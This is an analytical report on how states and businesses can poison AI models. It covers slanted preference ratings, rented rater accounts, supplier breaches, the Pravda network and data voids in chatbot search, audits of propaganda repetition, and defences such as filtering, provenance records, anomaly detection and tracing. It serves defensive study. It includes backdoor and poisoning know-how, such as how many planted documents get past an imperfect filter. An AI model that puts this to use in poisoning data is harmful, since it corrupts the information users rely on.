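Raters can discreetly hand their work to a chatbot. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West repeated a text-summarising task on Amazon's crowd-work site, Mechanical Turk. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model. The study was small and involved writing, not choosing between answers. Chatbot use may be even harder to detect when workers only pick an answer, because they submit no text to examine. If they copy a chatbot's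 choices, the preference data will reflect any slant in that chatbot.

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigates a black market in accounts for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. Outlier pays Europeans and Americans more than workers in poorer countries, so people in Kenya, for example, have a reason to work through a Spanish or Canadian account. They connect through a residential proxy, which makes their traffic appear to come from a private home and is harder to detect than a commercial VPN.

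Two reporters for AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, tested this market under false names. One seller began to open an account with the details of a supposed Spanish resident. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification, so they did not find out whether the account would have passed. Another seller offered an account for $70, then asked for $30 more. After receiving the $100, he demanded another $50 and never handed over the account.

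The investigation is therefore firm evidence that people advertise such accounts, but weaker evidence of how many of the accounts work. One seller said he obtained ten accounts a day. A man who ran a team of workers said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, which suggests that its checks have some effect. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every worker's identity and looks for suspicious behaviour, but did not directly answer when asked whether the people who sign up are the ones who do the work.

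Renting an account avoids the identity check because a real person has already passed it. One Kenyan worker said the Canadian owner of an account gave him half the earnings. A state could use the same arrangement. An Outlier account costs far more than a fake social media account, but the buyer can also earn wages with it. At the $35 an hour that one seller advertised, a buyer would recover the original $70 price in two hours. AlgorithmWatch suspected criminal networks and reported no link to a government.

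### Breaches at data suppliers

An attacker who got into a supplier's systems could corrupt feedback without posing as a rater. In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI had left confidential training material for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, adds that outsiders could edit some of the files. If those files included raters' instructions, someone could have changed which answers hundreds of honest workers marked as good. Neither report describes anyone doing this.

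A larger breach followed at Mercor, a company valued at $10 billion that recruits experts to produce training data. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). Mercor confirmed in April 2026 that attackers might have obtained company and user data. The attackers got in through malicious code planted in an update to LiteLLM, an open-source tool for connecting software to AI models, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026).

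Meta stopped working with Mercor while it investigated, a company spokesman confirmed in a newspaper report reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI also investigated but did not pause its projects, according to The Next Web (2026). OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports that the exposed material included contractors' biometric data and screenshots, and that Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits by late April. That summary is AI-generated, so it is less reliable than the company's confirmation. Mercor disputes the claims in the lawsuits.

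The reports on Mercor concern stolen information, not altered training data, but the theft could help a later poisoning attempt. A state could learn from project documents what raters work on and how a developer checks them, and contractors' identity data could help someone impersonate a trusted rater. The breach also shows how one supplier can expose several competing laboratories at once. If a supplier sold slanted data to all of them, the same slant could appear in several models, and comparing the models with one another would not reveal it.

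### North Korean workers in American companies

North Korea has shown that a government can place people in remote jobs in large numbers. Its workers pose as Americans or other foreigners, do ordinary technical work and send most of their pay to the state. Helpers in the United States run "laptop farms", which are homes where they keep employers' computers switched on so that workers abroad can control them. The table covers three American criminal cases, based on the Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, the Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* and Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*:

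| Case | US companies affected | Money involved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop farms run from New Jersey, 2021 to 2024 | More than 100 | More than $5 million in revenue | Two guilty pleas; sentences of 108 and 92 months |
| Sale of stolen American identities from Ukraine | 40 | More than $1.4 million forfeited | Guilty plea; sentence of 60 months |
| Helpers in Pennsylvania and Texas | About 70 | More than $3 million in revenue | Indicted in October 2026 |

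The first two cases are strong evidence, because the defendants pleaded guilty. The third consists of allegations that no court has yet tested. Around the same time, officials searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and seized about 187 devices, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions* (2026).

The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) puts the number of North Korean IT workers in the thousands. Americans now appear on camera, attend interviews and provide fingerprints for them. Some of the workers pass jobs on to freelancers in countries such as Pakistan and Nigeria, so an employer who found the freelancer might still not discover the North Korean government's involvement. The FBI recommends repeating identity checks throughout employment, but warns that aggressive screening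 could harm many legitimate workers.

None of the three court cases involved a job rating AI answers, but the workers' skills would transfer easily to one. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026) says the workers already use the kind of online contracting platforms through which companies hire freelancers. Rating work may also require less deception than a full-time job, which can involve regular meetings and a company laptop.

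Quality checks might not expose state-backed raters. Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025) reports one employer's reaction to a warning about a suspected North Korean: "You guys better be right, because that is my best guy." A state-backed rater could do equally good work on nearly everything. If 2 per cent of the answers concerned the state's chosen subject, the rater could rate all of them wrongly and still be right up to 98 per cent of the time.

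North Korea's known motive is money, however. The US Treasury accused one manager in Russia of making sure that workers met earnings targets (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). A worker who slanted ratings would earn nothing extra and could lose the job. Some workers also steal data. In 2024, one took controlled technical files from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The FBI says that North Korea is the only country to have put national resources into this kind of employment fraud, so the cases demonstrate a method that other governments could copy but are not known to use.

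### No known case of a state poisoning preference data

There is no publicly known case of a state poisoning preference data. How much that absence is worth depends on the chance that an attack, if it had happened, would have become public. Call that chance *d*. If there are no false reports, then

odds of an attack after hearing of none = odds before × (1 − *d*)

Suppose someone starts with a 20 per cent belief that an attack has taken place (odds of 0.25). If *d* is 0.9, the lack of a case lowers the odds to 0.025 and the belief to about 2 per cent. If *d* is 0.1, the odds fall only to 0.225 and the belief to about 18 per cent.

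For a crude attack on a popular chatbot, *d* is probably high. Users and staff noticed the sycophantic GPT-4o within days, and a similarly broad change in political answers would attract attention even if nobody could identify the culprit at first. So the lack of a known case is reasonable evidence that no such attack has happened.

*d* is probably much lower for a slant on one narrow subject. Outsiders can see a fake Facebook page, but only the AI company and its suppliers can see who gave which ratings. They may not look for a pattern, and they have commercial reasons to keep quiet if they find one. The New Jersey scheme ran for about three years before federal agents searched the laptop farms in October 2024, even though it collected salaries from more than 100 companies and used hundreds of computers in private homes.

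## Audits of chatbots that search the web

Researchers have tested how chatbots use web pages much more often than they have studied poisoned ratings, because anyone can ask a chatbot about the war in Ukraine and read the reply. Audits since 2025 report that chatbots repeat Russian propaganda in 5 to about 70 per cent of answers. The figures vary this much largely because the auditors asked different questions and defined repetition differently. Much of this work began with the Pravda network.

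### The Pravda network

Viginum discovered the network while investigating a French-language site, pravda-fr.com, which shared servers and page templates with many others. Viginum's *Portal Kombat* (2024) lists 193 sites:

| Group | Sites | Created | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local news portals | 147 | 2013 to 2023 | People in Russian and Ukrainian towns |
| Sites with "-news.ru" addresses | 41 | April to December 2022 | Russian speakers in Ukraine |
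| Pravda sites | 5 | 2023 | People in France, Poland, Spain, the German-speaking countries, Britain and the US |

The five Pravda sites publish no original articles. Software copies posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, then translates them, sometimes badly. One French article called the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, "The Column". The sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months of 2023, but averaged only about 31,000 visits each that November. Pravda-fr.com was not among the first results when Viginum searched for broad terms such as "Russia War", but it was the top Google result for the much narrower "leader palestine syndicate".

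In a second *Portal Kombat* report, Viginum traced the sites to TigerWeb, a web design company in Simferopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. TigerWeb also sells search engine optimisation, which aims to move pages up in search results. Its founder had worked for a company under the information ministry of Crimea's Russian-run government. Viginum suspects that TigerWeb works for a client, but has not identified one. It found technical similarities with Inforos, a group of websites that the US government attributes to Russian military intelligence, but they were not enough to establish a connection.

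EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) reports that the network had expanded within weeks of being exposed. A year later, American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted 97 sites on 182 domains and subdomains, including sites about NATO and Emmanuel Macron and others aimed at African and Asian countries.

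That report is also the source of the widely quoted estimate that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. The researchers counted the articles on ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours, found an average of 213 per site, and scaled this up to 97 sites and a full year. One Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the articles in the sample, and without it the same method gives about 2 million. But the sample also missed some of the busiest sites, including the one aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, a rate of more than 600,000 a year. Many of the network's articles are translations of one another.

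Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, wrote that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that these are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems. But the figure is a yearly rate estimated from a few days in early 2025, and an article on the web does not necessarily reach a model.

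### What its operators want

The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, proposed that the network may exist to feed language models. It called this LLM grooming, which means publishing text in bulk so that models absorb or cite it. Its main evidence is that the sites serve human readers poorly, with no search function, bad formatting and unreliable scrolling. It also considered two other explanations, that the operators want to saturate the web in general or that they want people to believe a claim because they have seen it in several places.

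Sadeghi and Blachez also quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark is good evidence that people in Moscow were discussing the idea, but he was not speaking for TigerWeb or its unknown client.

Much of the evidence fits the older aim of reaching human readers just as well. TigerWeb's founder was registering news portals in 2013, almost a decade before ChatGPT, and the bad formatting may be carelessness. Joseph Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, told Pulse Z that the network is "playing a numbers game" to get in front of real people who are researching Russia. A site designed to rank well in search engines will also reach chatbots that use them, whatever its owner intended. DFRLab's judgement that the operators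 are almost certainly targeting models therefore seems too confident. Deliberate targeting has probably become more likely since 2025, however, because the operators have learned from news reports around the world that their articles appear in chatbot answers.

### Five audits and what they counted

In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites' reliability, reported that ten chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33 per cent of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested similar claims the following month and got 5 per cent (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). In July 2026, the US broadcaster NPR ran a test with NewsGuard in which chatbots debunked about three-quarters of false stories (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that assesses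 news sites, then reported a figure of about 70 per cent in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). In December 2026, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* summarised a much larger study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that found less than 10 per cent.

| Audit | Questions | Chatbots or models | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
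| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories from the Pravda network, each asked in three ways | 10 | 450 | 33% repeated the false claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts based on the network's claims | 4 | 416 | 5% supported the false claim |
| NPR | 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, each asked in two ways | 6 | 180 | About 25% failed to debunk it clearly |
| GDI | Contested or false claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 2 | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim, with or without a warning |
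| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000, generated by software from Kremlin propaganda and news reports | 5 | Almost 90,000 | Under 10% agreed with a Kremlin narrative |

GDI's figure is high partly because of how it counted. One of its questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. Mistral Large, a French model, replied in one test that it had. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. By GDI's definition, both answers repeated the claim. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28 per cent and Mistral in 48 per cent. As a share of all answers, that is

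Claude: 0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 20%

Mistral: 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 34%

These figures are a fairer comparison with the other audits than 70 per cent is.

NewsGuard's counts are harder to check. The Decoder reports that in March 2025, 33.5 per cent of answers repeated the false story, 48.2 per cent debunked it and 18.2 per cent were inconclusive. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts or coding rules, and that it counted some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. In a later audit, NewsGuard (2025) reported a "fail rate" of 40 per cent, which combined the 28 per cent of answers that gave false information with the 12 per cent in which the chatbots declined to answer.

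Other studies count citations. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from a Washington think tank, found that 57 per cent of responses from three models cited state-aligned media. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports a test of four chatbots in which 35 per cent of answers on foreign policy cited state-controlled sources. These percentages are weak evidence of how often chatbots mislead people, because an answer may link to a Russian news agency to rebut it. They can also be too low if a chatbot doesn't list its sources, as Claude sometimes didn't when it searched the web in GDI's test.

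NewsGuard's results and those of Alyukov and colleagues differ much less in how often chatbots cited Pravda sites. According to Riddle, 56 of NewsGuard's 450 answers (12 per cent) linked to these sites. Alyukov and colleagues found such links in 34 of 416 answers (8 per cent), and only four of those 34 used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The larger difference is in what the chatbots did with the network's claims, or in how the auditors judged it.

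Audit results also depend on how the questions are worded. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says the company tests chatbots with prompts modeled on curious users, people who ask leading questions, and malicious users who want propaganda written for them. Averaging the results across these groups mixes accidental errors with deliberate misuse. NPR used only neutral and leading questions. When it asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had actually shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise.

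The language of the question can also affect the result. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots with pro-China falsehoods and typical user questions. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33 per cent of the time in Mandarin and 24 per cent in English, which NewsGuard attributes to the different sources available in each language. Both NPR and Alyukov and colleagues asked their questions only in English.

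### Small samples and selected questions

NewsGuard's 450 answers in March 2025 concerned only 15 stories. Some stories fool many chatbots and others fool none, so 30 answers about one story carry less information than answers about 30 different stories. A standard correction is

effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of answers, *m* is the number of answers about each story, and ρ measures how similar the answers about the same story are, from 0 to 1. If ρ were 0.3, the 450 answers would be equivalent to about 46 independent ones, and the margin of error around 33 per cent would be about 14 percentage points instead of 4. The same problem affects the 416 answers that Alyukov and colleagues collected, which came from only 13 prompts.

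Greene and Shapiro asked 6,000 questions, which largely removes sampling error. They argue that earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they asked too few questions. A small sample makes an estimate less certain, but it does not make it too high on average. A better explanation is that the earlier auditors chose questions that chatbots were likely to get wrong.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 70 per cent of its answers on subjects that only propagandists cover, 5 per cent of its answers about well-known falsehoods, and 1 per cent of its answers to ordinary news questions. Four auditors each ask it 100 questions:

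| Auditor | Subjects only propagandists cover | Well-known falsehoods | Ordinary news | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| B | 40 | 60 | 0 | 31% |
| C | 5 | 95 | 0 | 8% |
| D | 1 | 4 | 95 | 2% |

For auditor B, the calculation is (40 × 0.70 + 60 × 0.05) / 100 = 0.31. All four auditors have measured the same chatbot correctly. The real audits also used different models at different times, but selection alone could produce a gap as wide as the one between GDI's results and Greene and Shapiro's.

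GDI's figure is therefore useful for judging what happens when someone asks about a claim that reliable outlets have ignored. NewsGuard's shows how vulnerable chatbots were in early 2025 to particular falsehoods, including when users tried to extract them. Greene and Shapiro provide the best estimate of how often leading models adopt the Kremlin's arguments about Ukraine across a wide range of questions. They found even lower rates for ordinary questions about the war. When the models presented the Kremlin's view of events, they questioned it more than half the time.

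None of these audits measures how often the public receives false answers, which depends on what people actually ask. Google told NPR that its test questions were "rare", but only companies such as Google know how often people ask such questions. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on real use.

NPR compared chatbots with ordinary web search, which is often the alternative. It counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant result repeated the falsehood, and an AI answer as a failure if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries shown above search results failed more often. Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the false stories. The four search engines included Russia's Yandex, which may have made ordinary search look worse.

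### How a data void works

A data void is a subject on which little reliable text exists, so a few publishers can dominate it. If a user asks a chatbot whether Russia controls Crimea, thousands of pages compete for the few places in its search results. But nearly all the pages that mention the village of Volnoye repeat the same statement by the Russian defence ministry. Reliable coverage may never fill this void, because newspapers seldom report that an obscure village has *not* changed hands. A government can create such a void by inventing an event.

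In a data void, where few other pages cover a subject, a hundred copies of an article may have little advantage over one. Publishing in bulk still helps a propagandist because it covers more subjects. Nobody can predict which obscure question a user will ask, but a network that publishes thousands of articles a day is more likely to have a page that matches it.

Alyukov and colleagues found that all 34 answers with Pravda links came from narrow prompts, and none from their three prompts about widely debunked claims. They conclude that data voids explain the links better than LLM grooming does, because successful grooming should affect all kinds of prompts. Their result is good evidence that the network had little influence on well-covered subjects, but it does not rule out grooming by deliberately filling data voids, which would produce the same pattern. The network had already ranked well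 on narrow searches in 2023.

Voids also open when a story is new. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a case from the 2026 US midterm elections. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people watched it within a day, before X suspended the account. Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos.

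The next morning, NewsGuard found that Google's AI Overview and Gemini, as well as Microsoft's Copilot, repeated the accusation. The video had given people a reason to ask about the accusation, but there was still no authoritative rebuttal to retrieve. The AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter. Since the video was less than a day old, the claim almost certainly reached these products through retrieval, not training.

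NewsGuard's check shows that the chatbots could repeat the accusation, but not how many voters saw them do so. It is also unclear whether Storm-1516 was trying to reach chatbots or just benefited from them. Either way, a falsehood released shortly before a vote only has to last until people have voted, so the usual defence of waiting for journalists to correct it may be too slow.

### Companies that plant pages

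Businesses exploit the same weakness to sell products. Marketing agencies now offer "generative engine optimisation", the practice of writing and placing pages so that chatbots will cite them. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2023, found that adding quotations, statistics and references could raise a page's visibility in AI answers by up to 40 per cent. Some of this is ordinary marketing, but it becomes spam when a company invents reviews or secretly pays for a "ten best" list that puts its own product first.

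A single web page can be enough to change chatbots' answers. In early 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that named him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim. Nobody else had written about the subject, so his page had no competition. A small company can create a similar gap in coverage around its own name or a narrow product category.

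TigerWeb has built websites for restaurants, sports organisations and transport companies, and it sells these commercial clients the same skill that took pravda-fr.com to the top of Google. A state can also hire an agency that doesn't vet its clients' politics.

As with email spam, defenders have more leverage over a business than over a state. A page planted by a business has to name the product it promotes, so investigators can usually guess who benefits. A search engine can then demote the company's own website, so the company loses customers, and regulators can pursue it for hidden advertising.

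### Defences for retrieval

GDI tested blocking as a defence by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. In 34 matched pairs of answers, the listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and for one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed (10 and 13 out of 34). With so few answers, the margin of error on the difference is more than 20 percentage points, so the test may have missed a useful effect. GDI has long promoted exclusion lists, which makes the disappointing result more credible.

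Blocking a site is likely to have a limited effect because, as with training data, it does not block copies of the site's text elsewhere. Chatbots may also pick up the Pravda network's claims from Wikipedia articles that cite it. According to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), about four-fifths of those links were on pages in Russian or Ukrainian.

Blocking domains takes little effort, and site operators don't always make it difficult. The Pravda network moved from separate domains, such as pravda-fr.com, to subdomains of news-pravda.com, so one blocklist entry can cover them all. Blocking openly state-run media has a greater downside, because a user may want to know what the Russian government claims.

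FDD recommends ranking state-controlled media lower instead. This keeps the pages available and should help when better sources exist, but it cannot help when state media are the only source. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are more often inaccurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Ranking is also less effective when reliable newspapers block AI crawlers and state media do not.

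A developer could rank individual pages by what they claim, and *SWARM* (2026) provides data for training a system to do this. It searched for 20 pro-Kremlin narratives in nine languages on four search engines, and human annotators judged whether each of the 2,183 resulting documents supported the narrative. A detector trained on this data might recognise a familiar argument on an unfamiliar website, but it would be less useful against a new accusation invented by Storm-1516.

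Filling gaps in coverage is slower but more direct. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with news organisations to publish reliable material on neglected subjects. Wack and colleagues found that fact-checks may greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data. However, journalists cannot cover every village in Ukraine, and a state can invent claims faster than they can investigate them.

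Labelling sources helps users judge a claim that the chatbot cannot check. In GDI's test, Claude warned about or contradicted the claim in 60 per cent of the answers that repeated it, while Mistral did so in 20 per cent. But a label works only if the chatbot recognises the source. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, 30 answers linked to Pravda sites without using them to support a false claim, and only one of them explicitly called a Pravda site a source of disinformation. About a third presented the network's claims as part of "conflicting reports", which gives an invented story the same standing as a genuine report.

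The position of a warning also matters. When NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never reported it; a video had impersonated the magazine. The chatbot did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

The defence best suited to data voids is for a chatbot to decline to answer when it finds too few independent sources. If 40 sites carry the same defence ministry statement, the chatbot should count them as one source. To do this, it must trace copied and translated text to its origin. Social media posts about a viral video are not independent evidence either.

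A chatbot that refuses to discuss thinly sourced claims would also withhold early reports of real events, which are thinly sourced too. If 80 of 100 such reports were true, it would withhold 80 true reports to stop 20 false ones. NewsGuard's "fail rate" gives developers little reason to be cautious, since it counts a refusal as just as bad as a falsehood. A better response to a question like the one about Volnoye is to say who made the claim and that no independent source has confirmed it, as Claude did.

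Developers would have to test such a rule by asking each question many times, because a chatbot's answers can vary. Across eight attempts, Mistral's answers about Volnoye ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact. Developers would also need questions that auditors had not already published. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions its AI summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. This fixed those answers but doesn't show how Bing would handle the next false story.

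A state could also exploit a rule that makes a chatbot refuse to answer whenever sources disagree. A government could then suppress accurate answers about a massacre by publishing enough denials. The rule for handling disagreement therefore has to depend on how much independent evidence supports each account, not merely on whether someone disputes it.

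## Tests of defences for training data

Removing text from a trained model is much harder than removing a page from a chatbot's search results. Developers can keep planted text out of the corpus, limit its effect during training, or look for the damage in the finished model. Most tests of these defences have used small models and fine-tuning data (the smaller sets of examples used in later training), so they are only a rough guide to protecting a commercial model's pretraining.

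### Source lists and topic filters

The Latvian company Tilde made the best-documented attempt to filter state propaganda out of a pretraining corpus when it built TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 34 European languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, the developers first removed domains on public and custom blacklists, including Russian state outlets banned under EU law and sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. They describe complying with these bans as a legal duty, not an editorial choice.

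The Russian text left after blacklisting still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so the developers sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters, using a statistical method that groups documents by the words they share. They deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. The filtering removed about 5 per cent of Russian documents.

This method sorts documents by subject, not by the position they take. An exiled Russian newspaper's report on a massacre in Ukraine could easily end up in the same cluster as the Russian defence ministry's denial. State outlets supplied only 1.0 per cent of the Russian pages in FineWeb's multilingual companion, one of TildeOpen's sources, so a filter that removes 5 per cent probably deletes a lot of other material.

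The developers mainly argue that Russian law has already made the text one-sided. Publicly opposing the war can bring up to 15 years in prison, and a December 2022 law restricts speech on LGBT subjects. Another of their arguments is weaker because it relies on the doubtful figure of 3.6 million Pravda articles in 2024.

Political bias remains a risk. The topic filter applied only to Russian, so the model learned about the war mainly from text in other languages. The developers argue that people can express a range of views in those languages. The filter may be sensible for a European model, but a government could use the same procedure to remove its critics' writing from training data. The developers also accept that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forums.

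Nobody knows how well the filter worked, because the developers did not train an unfiltered model for comparison or test the finished model for political bias. They warn that the model may still reproduce Russian propaganda. Training took about 1.5 million GPU-hours, which explains why they did not train a second model. It would need less compute to train small models further on Russian text with and without the deleted clusters and compare their answers, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese newspapers.

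A filter for political topics offers little protection against backdoors. Hu and colleagues wrote their poisoned documents as ordinary software documentation, such as forum answers and change logs, unrelated to war or history.

### Comments and page snapshots

Graf and colleagues, who estimated how often planted comments reach a corpus, propose three defences but tested none of them.

Extraction software could delete comments or filter them more strictly than the main text, instead of scoring the whole page at once. Deleting comments from news sites would remove little useful text. But on forums and question-and-answer sites, users' posts are the main text, and a developer who exempted these sites would leave attackers a place to post.

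A developer could also give less weight to pages that let people post without an account, but this would penalise the honest articles on those pages too. Changing website software may work better, because WordPress runs about 85 per cent of the pages with comments. If it required an account by default, attackers would have fewer places to post, though cheap fake accounts would limit the benefit.

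The third proposal is to compare snapshots of the same page from different crawls and flag pages where new user content has appeared. But new comments are normal on any active site, so the check would produce many false alarms. It also needs an earlier snapshot, and about a third of the addresses in the August 2026 archive were new to Common Crawl. None of these measures affects what a government publishes on its own websites.

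### Checksums and signed records

On 22 May 2025, US agencies and their partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand published joint advice on protecting AI data, according to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). The advice, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), is mainly for organisations that use AI, such as defence contractors and federal agencies, but also covers building large models.

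It recommends provenance tracking, which means recording where each piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. Developers should calculate a hash for each file and verify it before training. Whoever changes the data should digitally sign the new version, and the records should go into a ledger that allows additions but no silent alterations. If the database fails its check at the start of a training run, the developer should stop and investigate.

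These measures protect data after collection, so they would expose an intruder who altered stored preference data at a supplier. They would miss a dishonest rater, because that rater's signature would be valid, although the records would help a developer remove everything the rater had submitted. Similarly, a valid signature on an article from a Russian state outlet confirms its source but does not show that the article is true.

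The NSA concedes that hashes don't suit web crawls, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with. It suggests relying on consensus instead, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. That would stop someone who controls one site, but not a network like Pravda, unless the developer recognised the copies. It would also discard reporting that only one newspaper had published.

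Some of the other advice works better against a careless attacker than a patient one. The guidance treats sudden changes in a system as more likely to be an attack than gradual ones, but a state can spread its poisoned text over years. The guidance also recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned data, but this would not have stopped the simple backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted later that year.

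The NSA calls filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and does not prescribe a method, but it says model providers should ideally be able to describe their filters and give evidence that they work. Developers differ in how much of this they publish. *TildeOpen LLM* describes its filters in detail but does not test how they affect the model's answers. Meta has given no figures for its filtering of known influence operations. The Olmo 3 developers published their whole pipeline, so both researchers and attackers can test what passes through it.

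### Detecting poisoned examples

The guidance also recommends anomaly detection, which means looking for training examples that differ statistically from the rest. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors, and a language model that judged each example's quality, on a set of mathematics problems with 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 clean ones. The cutoff for the anomaly scores flagged 2 per cent of the examples, or about 100. Picking that many at random would catch about two poisoned examples on average, but most versions of the detectors caught none.

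The poisoned examples were well written, on topic and free of harmful content, so they had few features a detector could flag. Propaganda in the form of ordinary news would probably be hard to detect for the same reason. The test covers only one dataset and one kind of attack. Cruder poison, such as random characters, should be easier to detect.

Even a good detector may not prevent a backdoor. If a filter catches a share *c* of planted documents and an attacker needs 250 to get through, the attacker has to submit

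250 / (1 − *c*)

| Share of planted documents caught | Documents needed for 250 to get through |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2,500 |
| 99% | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 |

A state could publish any of these amounts. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all the poison. A filter that strict will probably also remove harmless text. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the 3.15 billion documents in the Olmo 3 mix, it would delete about 3 million harmless ones.

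An imperfect filter is more useful against narrative tilt, because it can reduce the amount of slanted text a model learns from. Removing half of a government's articles is worthwhile, although their effect on the model's answers may shrink by less than half.

### Tracing a behaviour to its source

If a model behaves suspiciously, a developer can try to find the training examples responsible. Many methods use gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model's parameters. If a training example and a suspicious answer have similar gradients, the example may have contributed to the answer.

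*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested tracing on a set of 5,000 fine-tuning examples. Five per cent of them contained a trigger that changed the sentiment of the model's answers. Standard gradient methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. A new method, based on gradients of the model's internal representations, found the poisoned examples with nearly 100 per cent precision.

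This result is much better than the anomaly detectors', but the investigators had an easier task. They started with a prompt that produced the bad behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger would not have such a prompt. They also had to search only 5,000 examples, while a pretraining corpus contains billions of documents.

The result can also depend on what the investigator measures. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) traced two kinds of corrupted examples, some with wrong answers and others with reasoning that did not match the question. Measures that included the model's reasoning were better at finding the corrupted reasoning, though the best measure also depended on the tracing method. An investigator who looks only at a model's final answer could therefore miss some of the poisoned examples.

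Narrative tilt is probably harder to trace than a backdoor. If a model repeats a government's account of a war, the cause may be a hundred thousand articles that each had a tiny effect. Provenance records can show which publishers supplied those articles, which would be more useful than a ranked list of documents.

### Guarantees from voting

Some defences have a mathematical proof that a limited amount of poisoned data cannot change the result. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends an existing method of this kind from classification to text generation.

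The developer divides the training examples into separate groups, trains one model on each group, and lets the models vote on every answer. A poisoned example can affect only the model that trained on it. The proof makes the pessimistic assumption that one bad example gives the attacker complete control of that model's vote. Moving one vote from the leading answer to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, so an answer is safe against *k* poisoned examples if

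V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2*k* + 1

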